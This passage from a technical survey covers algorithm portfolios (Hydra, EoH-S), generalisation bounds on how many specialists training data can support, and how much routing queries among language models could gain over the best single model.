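3. Build a SATzilla selector from all configurations so far, leaving out any that no longer help.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The new score also saves computing time, because the tuner can stop a run as soon as it takes longer than the portfolio did on that instance.

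Like any greedy method, Hydra can make poor early choices. With a 100-second limit and no portfolio yet, it would choose the generalist first. Adding one specialist in the second round would bring the average to 12.55 seconds, whereas the two specialists together average 0.1 seconds. The third round would add the missing specialist, and Hydra could then drop the generalist.

Xu and colleagues tested Hydra on a SAT local search solver with 41 parameters and about 5 × 10^12 configurations, using only formulas that have a solution. Each round used ten one-day tuning runs. They compared the result with 17 strong existing solvers. Six of these were configurations of the same program that they and a colleague had tuned earlier, each for one known family of formulas. The figures are PAR10 scores in seconds.

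| Formulas | Best of the 17 | SATzilla selector over all 17 | Hydra, one round | Hydra, seven rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six known families | 224.5 | 3.1 | 249.4 | 3.1 |
| Two of those families, from industry | 11.9 | 7.7 | 33.5 | 7.8 |
| Random | 1,129 | 814 | 1,167 | 631 |
| Handmade | 2,960 | 2,598 | 2,915 | 2,495 |

A single tuned configuration beat the best existing solver only on handmade formulas, and only slightly, so Hydra's gains come from the later rounds. The first two rows also compare the two orders of work. The six earlier configurations were built by dividing the formulas into known families, which took about 240 days of processor time. Hydra did as well without information about the families, in about 70 days for each row.

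The random formulas had no known families to divide by, but Hydra still ended with six configurations, and the selector sent between 12.5% and 23.9% of the training formulas to each. On the industrial formulas, the selector sent half of the training set to the configuration from round two, but Hydra replaced it in round three with a slightly better one for the same instances. The configuration from round six was useless, and Hydra dropped it immediately. A poor tuning run therefore wastes a round of computing but does not permanently weaken the portfolio.

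Xu and colleagues expect Hydra to help most where only one highly adjustable solver is competitive. They meant SAT to be a hard test because it has many strong and varied solvers.

### EoH-S: evolving a set of heuristics

*EoH-S* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same principle with a language model as the designer. It resembles EoH but aims for ten heuristics that do well together. It keeps each heuristic's score on every training instance, whereas EoH keeps only the average.

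In each round the language model writes ten new heuristics in one of two ways. In the first, EoH-S picks the two current heuristics with the largest difference in scores, summed over all instances. It tells the model that they suit different kinds of instance and asks for a heuristic unlike either. In the second, the model tries to improve one current heuristic, usually one with a good average score. EoH-S then pools the ten old and ten new heuristics and chooses the next ten greedily by marginal contribution. This takes at most 155 comparisons, while testing every set of ten would take 184,756. The proof above still applies, with a slightly weaker constant because Liu and colleagues measure the gain starting from the best single heuristic instead of from nothing. For ten heuristics it guarantees at least 59% of the best possible gain within the pool.

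Liu and colleagues compared EoH-S with EoH, FunSearch and ReEvo, another evolutionary method. Each method could evaluate 2,000 heuristics written by DeepSeek-V3. They also scored each rival's ten best heuristics as a set, with an oracle choosing among them, so that EoH-S did not benefit from having more heuristics. The table shows how much longer the tours were than a strong solver's on the travelling salesman problem.

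| Cities | Best rival, one heuristic | Best rival, ten heuristics | EoH-S, ten heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.2% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 14.9% | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| 200 | 16.8% | 12.4% | 9.0% |
| 500 | 18.5% | 15.7% | 11.1% |

Liu and colleagues describe the improvement over the second-best method as 50 to 60%, but their figures give 27 to 49%, which is still large. The test cities were spread evenly, whereas the training cities were in clusters. The ten heuristics with the best averages tend to resemble one another. In vehicle routing, one of ReEvo's ten was best on 119 of the 256 training instances, and two of EoH's ten were never best on any, while each of EoH-S's ten was best on at least one.

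A further experiment, on the 128 bin-packing training instances, removed one part of EoH-S at a time.

| Method | Bins above the theoretical minimum |
|---|---|
| Best fit | 3.99% |
| ReEvo, ten heuristics | 3.71% |
| EoH-S, keeping the ten best on average | 3.73% |
| EoH-S, without local improvement | 3.36% |
| EoH-S, without the contrasting pairs | 3.35% |
| EoH-S | 3.26% |

Most of EoH-S's gain comes from choosing the set by marginal contribution. Without that, it does no better than ReEvo's ten best. Asking the language model for something different helps much less, perhaps because its output already varies enough for a good selection rule to be effective.

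Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a set of heuristics is of little use when one heuristic suits nearly every instance. This limitation was visible in bin packing, where two of the ten heuristics were best on more than half of the instances, and EoH-S only matched best fit on one test set, with 1,000 items and bins of capacity 500.

### Which order to choose

Partitioning the problem class before designing any specialists requires labels or features that predict which solver will win. If they are wrong, the designer spends effort on sub-classes that don't need different solvers, or tunes one solver for instances that need several. But the design runs can all proceed in parallel, and the partition provides a rule for placing new instances, which InstSpecHH uses to send each one to the nearest cell.

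Adding complementary solvers requires only representative instances and a way to score solvers on them. But the rounds must run one after another, and every candidate has to run on instances from the whole class. The result also depends heavily on the mix of instances. If sub-class Z made up 2% of the instances instead of 20%, C would contribute under 2 seconds and might never be added to the set, whereas a partition would give Z its own specialist however rare it was.

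Choosing the right solver for each instance is harder than building a complementary set. A solver may win on a group of instances that no quickly computed feature identifies, and then only an oracle that always picks the best solver would benefit from it. Hydra partly guards against this by building a real selector in every round, although it still scores each new configuration as if the choice between it and the old portfolio were perfect. EoH-S has no selector, which matters most in problems like online bin packing, where a user cannot try all ten heuristics.

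When reliable labels exist, the two orders give similar results. Hydra matched the selector whose solvers included six configurations tuned for known families. In Hu and colleagues' test with equal budgets, EoH-S did about as well as InstSpecHH did with the true labels. DyCA, which regroups the instances during the search, beat both.

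## How many specialists the training data can support

A portfolio can also grow too large for its training data. With more specialists, each has fewer training instances, so a worse candidate is more likely to look best by chance. For example, one heuristic might solve 60% of the instances in a sub-class and another 50%. If their successes are independent and ties are broken at random, the worse heuristic will look better about 33% of the time when they are compared on 10 instances. With 30 instances, the number InstSpecHH used for each cell, this happens about 22% of the time, and with 100 about 8%.

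Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020) proved in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection* how this risk grows with the number of specialists. Their analysis covers solvers with one adjustable parameter and uses the same training instances both to choose the portfolio of settings and to train the selector.

### The terms of the bound

The generalisation error of a selector is the difference between its average performance on the training instances and its expected performance on new instances from the same distribution. With high probability, it is at most of the order

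H · √((d + κ log t) / N)

where N is the number of training instances, κ the portfolio size and H the highest value that the performance measure can take. The formula leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors, so it shows how the error scales but not how large it is. H matters because penalties stretch the scale. With a 1,200-second limit, H is 1,200 for plain running time and 12,000 for PAR10.

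Balcan and colleagues assume that performance on any one instance is a piecewise constant function of the parameter, so its graph has at most t flat pieces. This is common in solvers that make discrete choices, because a small change in the parameter usually leaves every choice the same, and the result jumps only at certain values where a choice changes. The effect of t grows with its logarithm, so going from a thousand pieces to a million only doubles it.

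The remaining term, d, measures how flexibly the selector can divide instances among the specialists. It is the Natarajan dimension, the size of the largest set of instances that the allowed selectors can assign freely between two specialists per instance. The two specialists can differ from instance to instance, and for each combination of choices there must be an allowed selector that makes it. Suppose a selector sends instances below some size to specialist A and the rest to B, and only the cut-off can vary. It can send any single instance to either specialist, but it can never send the smaller of two instances to B and the larger to A, so d is 1.

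With m features, the dimension grows as follows, again leaving out logarithmic factors.

| Selector | Growth of d |
|---|---|
| Fixed table of sub-classes | 0 |
| One weighted-sum model per setting, as in SATzilla07 | mκ |
| Nearest cluster centre, as in ISAC | mκ |
| One regression tree with up to ℓ leaves per setting | ℓκ |

The proof counts the different sets of results a learner could obtain on the training instances, because the more there are, the greater the chance that one looks good by luck. N staircases with t pieces each divide the parameter's range into at most Nt stretches within which no training result changes. Choosing κ settings therefore amounts to choosing κ stretches, which can be done in at most (Nt)^κ ways. For each choice, the selector can distribute the instances among the settings in at most N^d · κ^(2d) ways. The logarithm of the product gives the κ log t and d in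 the bound.

### A simple selector with a misleading average

Balcan and colleagues also proved that the error can be as large as H · √((d + κ) / N), up to logarithmic factors, so no general bound can avoid depending on portfolio size. Their example uses a selector that divides the instances in a fixed way.

Each instance z and each setting ρ is a number between 0 and 1. A setting scores 1 on z if z ≤ ρ, and 0 otherwise. The selector cuts the range into κ equal intervals and uses one setting for each, either the interval's right-hand end, which scores 1 on the whole interval, or its midpoint, which scores 1 only on the lower half. With four intervals, for example, the setting for the first is either 0.25 or 0.125.

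Every selector of this kind sorts the instances into the same intervals, so d is 0. But with two candidates for each of κ intervals, there are 2^κ selectors. On the κ instances at the right-hand ends of the intervals, these selectors produce every possible pattern of success and failure.

Suppose there are 100 intervals and the only instances that occur are their right-hand ends, all equally likely. In a training set of 1,000 random draws, each instance appears ten times on average, but some appear more often. A selector that succeeds only on the instances drawn more than ten times has a training average about 12 points above its true average. With 1,000 intervals and still 1,000 draws, a selector that succeeds only on the instances drawn more than once has a gap of about 37 points. It takes 10,000 draws to bring the gap back to about 12 points.

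Balcan and colleagues conclude that overfitting is inevitable with a large portfolio, which is more than this example shows. The right-hand setting never does worse than the midpoint, so a learner that picked the best training average would choose well nearly everywhere. The example proves only that some selector's training average is badly misleading. That hurts the final choice when candidates are close in quality, like the two heuristics that solve 60% and 50%.

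### The price of more specialists

Multiplying κ by ten makes both κ log t and the clustering selector's mκ about ten times as large, so N has to grow about tenfold to keep the bound the same. If 1,000 training instances are enough for 5 specialists, 50 specialists need about 10,000 and 500 need about 100,000. If the training set stays at 1,000, going from 5 to 50 specialists makes the bound about three times as large. The amount of computing grows faster than the training set, because most selectors need the result of every solver on every training instance, so ten times as many solvers and ten times as many instances require a hundred times as many runs.

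For a selector that clusters instances, the bound is of the order H · √(mκ / N). If n = N / κ is the average number of training instances per cluster, this becomes H · √(m / n). The bound therefore depends on the number of instances per specialist relative to the number of features, m, so adding features also requires more data to keep the bound the same.

Adding specialists can still be worthwhile despite the larger error, because each one fits its own sub-class better. In an invented example, κ specialists lose 40/κ seconds because they fit their sub-classes imperfectly, and 80 · √(κ / N) seconds because the designer chose them using limited data. The table gives the total loss in seconds.

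| Specialists | 1,000 training instances | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5 | 40.8 | 40.1 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 25.7 | 8.4 | 1.2 |

Under these assumptions, the best number of specialists grows only with the cube root of the data. The best portfolio has 10 specialists with 1,000 instances and 100 with 1,000,000.

The related theory of deferral, in which a program decides which of several experts should handle a case, gives a more pessimistic estimate of how much data is needed. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), the learner saves money by consulting only some of the experts on each training case. The bound on its error is proportional to the number of experts divided by the square root of the number of training cases, so ten times as many experts would need about a hundred times as many cases to keep the same bound. Because this is only an upper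 limit on the error, fewer cases may be enough.

### The CPLEX experiment

Balcan and colleagues tested the trade-off on CPLEX, the solver that ISAC and Hydra-MIP also tuned. They varied a parameter between 0 and 1 that influences which variable CPLEX splits on next, and measured the size of the resulting search tree. Each instance was an auction with bids on bundles of goods, and the solver had to find the best set of winning bids. Half of the instances came from one generator and had 200 bids on 100 goods, and half came from another and had 400 bids on 200 goods. Each instance had 140 features.

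They built the portfolio greedily on 1,000 instances. For each setting, they then trained a random forest on between 100 and 200,000 instances to predict the tree size. The selector ran the setting with the smallest predicted tree. The test set had 10,000 new instances.

With 200,000 training instances, test performance kept improving up to 10 settings, the largest portfolio in that comparison, although it fell further behind training performance. With 100 or 1,000 training instances and up to 20 settings, test performance improved at first and then became strictly worse. Balcan and colleagues show this turning point on a graph but don't give a number. In the poster for the paper, Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2021) plot the results for the small training sets on a scale from 0.89 to 1.01, where 1 is the best single setting, so the selector shrank the trees by at most about 11% with the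 small training sets. The scale for the larger training sets goes down to 0.7.

The decline probably comes from predictions that are too low, which can also make SATzilla slower when a solver is added. Balcan and colleagues varied the amount of data for the forests but not for the portfolio, so their experiment shows the effect of having too little data for selection. It does not test the effect of tuning each specialist on too few instances, which is the greater worry with InstSpecHH.

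### Losses that more data does not cure

The theorem covers the loss from having too few examples, but not the loss from wrong assignment. It compares a selector's average performance in training with its later performance, and does not require either to be good. A selector that sends most instances to the wrong specialist may do equally badly in training and afterwards, giving a generalisation error of zero. A second theorem by Balcan and colleagues compares the selector with the best possible portfolio of the same size, with an oracle choosing from it. It subtracts, as a separate term, how far the selector falls short of an oracle on the training set. This term can be calculated from the training data, but the theorem puts no limit on it.

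Routers for language models show both problems. In *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026), three learned routers were tested on their own training queries and still chose the strongest model too often, where an oracle would have used cheaper ones. A router in *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning* (2025) fit its training queries well but was unreliable on new ones. The paper explains that the surface of a mathematics problem does not reveal how hard it is. More examples help little if the features lack the necessary information. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), Lu, Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average with over 300,000 training queries, larger encoders and fine-tuning.

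Adding specialists can lower accuracy because of how the system is trained. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier that could pass a picture to one of several simulated dog experts. Each expert was 85% accurate on its own five breeds, 75% accurate on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Adding experts lowered the system's accuracy, although an ideal selector could only gain from them. The standard training objective rewards passing the picture to every expert who answers correctly, so the experts' combined weight grows with their number and the correct label stands out less. If the two most likely breeds have true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, one expert who is 85% accurate shrinks the 0.7 difference to 0.38 in the training objective, and nine more who are 75% accurate shrink it to 0.08. Changing the objective to count only one correct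 expert per picture largely fixed the problem.

New instances may also differ from the training instances, which is called distribution shift. The theorem excludes this by assuming that both come from the same distribution. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tests a router that tries to pick the language model with the most varied answers to an open-ended question. Increasing its training set from 500 to 1,000 queries raised its score on new queries from the same source from 25.28% to 26.27%, but its score on a different collection stayed at 22.58%. The SAT selectors that did worse than the best single solver on unfamiliar industrial formulas had a similar problem.

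*OOD-Chameleon* (2024), on choosing a learning algorithm for data that will shift, proposes that a selector can handle unseen shifts if its training examples covered that range of shifts densely enough. In optimisation, a common shift is in instance size, because people often test algorithms on small instances to save time and then run the winner on large ones. *Accelerating data-driven algorithm selection for combinatorial partitioning problems* (Chatziafratis, Karmarkar and colleagues, 2025) points out that this practice had no theoretical basis and develops the first theory of when performance on small instances predicts performance on large ones.

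### Sharing data between similar sub-classes

Balcan and colleagues' result describes the worst case, in which knowing what works for one sub-class doesn't help with the others. Real sub-classes are often similar, which is why InstSpecHH gained from borrowing heuristics from neighbouring sub-classes.

The best theoretical guide to how much sharing can help comes from a different problem, correcting probability forecasts that are systematically too high or too low. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (2026) studies this for many questions at once. Part of the correction is the same for every question, and the error in that part shrinks with the two-thirds power of the total number of labelled forecasts. With 100 questions and 30 labels each, pooling cuts this error by a factor of about 22. Each question also has its own offset. Estimating it from n labels adds an error of the order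 1/n, and ignoring it adds the square of its typical size. With 25 labels, a separate estimate is therefore worthwhile only if offsets are typically larger than about 0.2. Applied to algorithm selection, this suggests learning what the sub-classes have in common from all the data, and specialising only where they differ by more than the noise in the data.

Nearest-neighbour selectors share data without fixed sub-classes. According to *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025), they need far fewer examples than a parametric model if similar queries suit the same language models and the queries vary in only a few independent ways. The number of examples needed to find a neighbour within distance δ grows like (1/δ)^d, where d is now the number of independent ways the queries vary. For a distance of 0.1, this is on the order of 100 examples if d is 2 and a million if d is 6. *Pretrain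 Once, Route Anywhere* (2026) shares data more widely by pretraining a router on many different collections of models and queries instead of fitting it to one.

When the specialist is a prompt for a language model, the prompt's length matters in the way portfolio size does elsewhere. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that the number of examples needed for a prompt to carry over to new cases grows in proportion to its length, and that this rate is tight. By that measure, ten separate prompts of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) need about ten times as much data as one. If the ten shared 400 tokens and differed in only 100 each, only 1,400 tokens would need fitting instead of 5,000. The data requirement also falls if good prompts are partly predictable. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) derives bounds that use part of the data to estimate which prompts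 are plausible, then penalize only departures from those.

Language models add a second source of noise because the same model can answer the same question differently on another run. In Lee's comparison of 14 models, 5.37% of the results changed when Lee reran the whole experiment with identical settings. Repeating each question reduces this noise but does not replace a larger variety of questions. *Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling* (2026) bounds the error of combining several models' answers, and one term of that bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, however many answers the learner draws for each. Lee had 14 questions for each combination of task type and language, and therefore drew no conclusions about any single combination. A model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 11 percentage points on 14 questions, which is larger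 than most differences between good models.

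## How much choosing a language model per query could gain

Rice's model carries over to language models almost part by part. The problem space contains every query that users might send. The features are whatever a program can measure in a query before a model answers it, such as its length, its topic or its embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The algorithm space is the set of available models, and the selection mapping is the router. The performance measure is usually correctness minus a charge for the price:

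value = correctness − λ × cost

Here correctness is 1 or 0, and λ sets how much a dollar counts against a correct answer. Suppose a strong model is right on 90% of some group of queries at 10 cents each, and a cheap one is right on 80% at 1 cent each. The strong model costs 9 cents more per query and is right on 10 more queries in every 100, so each extra correct answer costs 90 cents. It is the better choice if a correct answer is worth more than that.

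### Where language models differ from solvers

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. A SAT solver's running time may also vary between runs, but any solution it returns is correct. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times on every question of 16 benchmarks. They scored consistency from 0, for a model that is right half the time on every question, to 100, for a model whose result on a given question never changes. The scores ranged from 76.3 to 90.2.

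Answers are also hard to check. A program can quickly test a proposed solution to a formula, but no comparable test exists for a legal memo. Even comparing an answer with a reference answer can be difficult. In Teng-Ruei Chen's *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding* (2026), two people judged each of 30 answers to graduate-level science questions against the reference, and they reached the same definite verdict on only 11. Automatic scorers also fail. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026), Josef Chen found that a faulty program for extracting answers had shifted one model's accuracy by 26 points. Such a fault can make two models look complementary when they are not.

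Finally, developers replace models often, and each replacement makes some of a router's training data obsolete. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists the older model as deprecated (*GPT-6 Astra*).

### Four conditions

The logic of algorithm selection carries over to a set of language models if four conditions hold:

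1. The models complement each other by more than chance, so that different models are reliably better on different queries.
2. Something visible before a model answers shows which one will do best.
3. There is enough labelled data in each sub-class to find its best model.
4. Choosing costs less than it gains.

SATzilla met all four conditions on random and handmade formulas. Its solvers succeeded on different formulas, its features took little time to compute compared with the 1,200-second limit, and it had thousands of training formulas. Complementarity comes first because it limits what any router can gain, however good its features and data are. It is also the easiest condition to test, since this requires only a record of which models answered which queries correctly.

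### Luck in the oracle

Routing benchmarks often run each model once per query and count the query as solved if any of the recorded answers is correct. No router can match this hindsight oracle. Suppose models A and B each have an independent 50% chance of answering a query correctly. A router succeeds 50% of the time whichever it picks. The hindsight oracle scores 75%, because both answers are wrong only a quarter of the time. The extra 25 points come from knowing which model happened to succeed. Two runs of A alone would also score 75%, so the score isn't evidence that the models differ.

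Teng-Ruei Chen separates the two quantities. If model m answers a query correctly with probability pₘ, then

best fixed choice = max pₘ

hindsight oracle = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_M)

The second formula assumes that the models' answers are independent. The difference between the hindsight oracle's score and the best fixed choice's score is the chance that the best model fails multiplied by the chance that at least one other succeeds, which is 0.5 × 0.5 in the example. This difference grows quickly with the number of models. With ten models that are each right 10% of the time, the best fixed choice scores 10% and the oracle scores 65%.

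Running each model several times on each query and letting the oracle pick the model with the best average reduces the effect of luck but does not remove it. The table shows what such an oracle would score if every model had a 50% chance of answering each query correctly, so the correct figure is always 50%.

| Runs per model | 2 models | 21 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 59% | 79% |
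| 30 | 55% | 67% |
| 100 | 53% | 59% |

Fowler and colleagues derive the approximation σ√(2 ln L / G) for this excess, where L is the number of models, G the number of runs and σ the typical variation between runs. Halving the excess therefore takes four times as many runs. But extra runs increase the excess if the oracle accepts a correct answer from any run. With ten runs each of A and B, that oracle would score almost 100%.

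In LLMRouterBench, the best model for each dataset averaged 73.10 and the oracle over 33 models averaged 91.64, but luck could account for much of that gap. Suppose that on every query the dataset's best model got wrong, each of the other 32 models had an independent 3.6% chance of being right. The oracle would then score 91.64, although no model could be relied on for any of those queries. Real models tend to fail on the same queries, so the chance would have to be higher, but a guess on a question with four options is right 25% of the time.

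One remedy is to run every option twice and count it only if it is right both times. Lee did this with 14 models, and *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) recommends it for choosing among different ways of producing an answer. The paper reports that, on one puzzle benchmark, two thirds of the methods that a search had marked as working failed when the answer options were reordered. The remedy works best with small sets of options. With models that are right half the time, it gives an oracle score of 44% for two models, which is slightly too low, but 94% for ten. Lee's oracle score may therefore still include some luck.

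### Two studies with 30 runs per model

In the July 2026 study, Teng-Ruei Chen used 30 stored answers per question from each of 11 open models.

| Benchmark | Best fixed choice per question | Hindsight oracle | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 500 grade-school maths questions | 98.98% | 99.35% | 0.37 |
| MATH-500, 500 competition maths problems | 87.71% | 91.26% | 3.54 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions | 82.69% | 87.79% | 5.10 |

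The last column is the credit that no router limited to one model per question could get. It is larger on the harder benchmarks because they contain more questions that several models sometimes answer correctly but none always does. There were 13 such questions out of 500 in GSM8K, 113 of 500 in MATH-500 and 73 of 198 in GPQA-Diamond. The average excess credit on those questions was similar across benchmarks, between 14 and 16 points.

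The excess also depends heavily on which models are in the pool. On GPQA-Diamond, it was 0.55 points for three sizes of Qwen2.5 and 9.63 points for one set of six models. Adding a model that is always right would reduce it to zero.

*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (November 2026), also by Teng-Ruei Chen, repeated the measurement on MATH-500 with newer models. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano and Nemotron Super, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, both averaged 96.1%. Meta's older Llama-3.3-70B averaged 76.2%. Each model answered every problem 30 times, for a total of 45,000 answers.

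| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Always Nemotron Nano | 96.13% |
| Best fixed choice per problem | 97.40% |
| Hindsight oracle, one run of each model | 97.4% to 98.6% |
| Any of three runs of Nemotron Nano correct | 97.99% |
| Any of one run of each model correct, on average | 97.99% |

The range for the hindsight oracle comes from calculating it separately on each of the 30 sets of runs. A benchmark that recorded only one set could show a gain over Nemotron Nano of 1.3 to 2.5 points, whereas the best fixed choice gains 1.27. For Llama and Nemotron Super alone, the oracle ranged from 95.2% to 98.0%, a spread almost five times the 0.58 points that the best fixed choice could add.

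The last two rows show that calling three different models was no better than calling the smallest of them three times. Both figures hold only if somebody can recognise a correct answer, which is easy in a benchmark with an answer key and much harder in practice.

Even the 1.27 points are somewhat optimistic, because the study used the same 30 runs to choose the best model for each problem and to score it. For the two Nemotron models, the best fixed choice for each problem gained 1.05 points. With 30 runs, luck adds at most about 5 points on a problem where both models are unsure, as in the table for equally able models. At most 63 of the 500 problems were like that, so luck explains at most roughly 0.65 of the 1.05 points. Some of the complementarity is therefore real, but it is small, partly because two models at 96% leave little room for improvement.

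### Larger pools and harder questions

Fowler and colleagues found more to gain with 21 models from 2025. The best model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%. The oracle that uses average scores over ten runs reached 89.4%, or 88.8% after a correction for luck. They made the correction by measuring how the oracle's score falls as the number of runs increases and extending the curve. In their simulations the curve took a predictable shape only after about 50 runs, so a correction based on ten is uncertain. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the correction removed 4.5 of the 17.8 points by which the oracle led the best model.

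Most of the paper's authors work at Martian, a company that builds routers, and its subtitle gives 82% as the performance that benchmarks miss. That figure is the reduction in errors from running all 21 models ten times each and letting a free, perfect judge pick a correct answer. The runs alone cost about 55 times as much as the best single model. Choosing one model per query, with the correction, removed 54% of the errors on average. That is still a large gain, but the baseline is already the best model for each benchmark, so a fixed table that assigns one model to each benchmark would achieve none of it.

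Josef Chen measures complementarity by counting the queries on which every model fails. If that share is β, no method that returns one of the models' answers can score above 1 − β, and the oracle's gain is

gain = share that the best single model gets wrong − β

Researchers more often report the correlation between each pair of models' errors, but these correlations do not determine β. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and any two of them are wrong together a quarter of the time. If their errors are independent, all three fail on an eighth of the queries. If the number of wrong models is always odd, all three fail on a quarter. If it is always even, they never all fail, and the oracle scores 100%. SATzilla's team looked for solvers with little correlation, which is a sensible way to find candidates, but researchers still have to measure the oracle's score directly.

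With 15 models, Chen found an oracle gain of 4.4 points on a mixture of fairly easy benchmarks and 12.0 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. These figures come from single runs, so they include luck. Multiple choice adds more, because a large pool nearly always contains a model that guesses correctly. Chen tested this by giving models the same 79 science questions with and without the answer options. With options, every question had at least one model that answered it correctly. Without them, 10 questions had none. Guessing had also helped the best model, whose accuracy fell from 91% to 77% without the options, so the oracle's lead stayed at about 9 or 10 points.

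Chen's results for MATH-500 look less reliable. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 problems, and the best model scored only 83.6%. In the November study, a much smaller pool of models solved every problem over 30 runs, and Nemotron Nano scored 96.1%. The grading or the way Chen ran the models may explain the difference.

### Certifying that a gap is real

In August 2026, *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* introduced a way to decide whether an oracle's lead could be an accident of the sample of questions. A simple test compares the oracle with the best model, but it ignores that the researcher picked the best model using the same questions. The new method allows for that choice:

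1. Calculate a range that very probably contains the oracle's true accuracy.
2. Calculate such a range for every model, wide enough that all of them very probably hold at once.
3. Subtract the highest upper end among the models from the lower end of the oracle's range. The gap is at least this large, with 95% confidence overall.

The paper applied this to eight small models from six families, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

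| Benchmark | Best single model | Oracle | Gap (points) | Certified range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 87.3% | 97.0% | 9.7 | 1.6–18.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 65.7% | 93.7% | 28.0 | 16.2–39.3 |
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | 66.0% | 86.0% | 20.0 | 4.1–35.6 |
| MMLU, 57 academic subjects | 60.7% | 91.3% | 30.7 | 18.1–42.6 |

All four gaps are certified, whereas a pilot with four models and at most 150 questions per benchmark certified only the HellaSwag gap. Each model gave the same answer every time it saw a question, so the gaps don't come from random variation between runs, but a repeated answer can still be a lucky guess. Three of the four benchmarks have four options per question, and on those at least one of eight models guessing independently would be right on 90% of questions. The oracle's 91.3% on MMLU is therefore weak evidence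 that the models know different things. GSM8K gives stronger evidence because its answers are numbers, which are harder to guess, but the certified gap there may be as small as 4.1 points.

A router also may not be able to close a certified gap, and the strongest routers in the study recovered only 7.5 to 14.4% of the gaps. The paper extends its method to calculate the most that a given feature could contribute. For a feature with few values, such as the type of task, that limit is the gain from choosing the best model for each sub-class.

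### Real differences between strong models

An oracle picks a winner separately for each query, so luck affects it more than it affects differences in average performance over many queries. Models differ on average in how often they guess, for example. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual questions that Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026, measures the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, among those it doesn't get right. This share was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, but its net score of 67 (right answers minus wrong ones) implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it didn't get right. In November, Artificial Analysis reported a share of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

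A low rate isn't enough to recommend a model, since one with only 1.7 billion parameters had a rate of 8%. The choice also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 43. Fable was right on 67% of the questions, and so wrong on 24%. Astra was right on at most 65% and wrong on at most 21%. If wrong answers do no harm, Fable is the better choice. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, Fable scores 67 − 72 = −5 per 100 questions and Astra at least 65 − 63 = 2. Users often know in advance how harmful a wrong answer would be, for example when a question about a drug dose comes up in a hospital.

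Models that score alike overall can also differ by type of work. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on its general index. On GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about long professional documents, it found that Astra met every criterion on 33.2% of the tasks and Fable on 26.2%. The test uses only 100 documents, so chance could explain part of that lead. Earlier that year, the top models in the six subject areas of Artificial Analysis's factual test came from three different companies.

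These profiles change quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead on the factual test to a low rate of guessing. A year later, Anthropic's best model led because of its accuracy, although it guessed often, so a rule that sent risky questions to Anthropic's models in 2025 would need to be rechecked.

### Which pools complement each other

Models complement each other least where one is nearly perfect, as on MATH-500 with the Nemotron models. There, making the best fixed choice of model for each problem adds about a point, and a second run of the same model helps about as much as a run of a different one. Large oracle gaps on multiple-choice tests, or from a single run of each of many models, are poor evidence that models complement each other more than this.

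The condition holds better for models of similar overall strength from different developers on hard tasks that leave room for improvement. Fowler and colleagues' figure of 6.4 points is the best estimate for such a pool, though newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The most dependable part of the gain comes from differences between types of work, or between queries where mistakes matter little and queries where they matter a lot. Differences between individual queries of the same type are harder to establish and use. Lu and colleagues found that routers mostly learn broad patterns of ability, not which model will succeed on a given hard query.

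The case for choosing a model per query is strongest when the pool mixes cheap and expensive models, because price differences are known in advance and aren't due to chance. In the November study, all three models solved 243 of the 500 problems in every run, so the cheapest would be enough for nearly half. Models that are equally good overall can also differ in price. GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's general index at about 40% of the cost per task. Fowler and colleagues calculated that an oracle could match the accuracy of the best model on each benchmark at 85% lower cost on average. A real router would save less, because the oracle's choices rely on knowing beforehand which queries the cheap models will get right.

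## What language-model routers achieve

A router chooses a model using only the query and a record of how the models did on earlier queries, while an oracle chooses with access to every model's answer. On public benchmarks, the best routers close at most about a fifth of the gap between the best single model and the oracle, and on some benchmarks almost none of it.

### How a router chooses

To build most routers, designers run every model in the pool on thousands of training queries and record which answers are right. An encoder, which is a small language model, turns each query into an embedding. Routers differ in how they use the embedding to choose a model.

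A nearest-neighbour router works like the SAT selector of Nikolić and colleagues. The router finds a fixed number of training queries whose embeddings are closest to the new query's and picks the model with the highest average score on them. If model A answered 71 of the 100 nearest queries correctly and model B 64, the router picks A.

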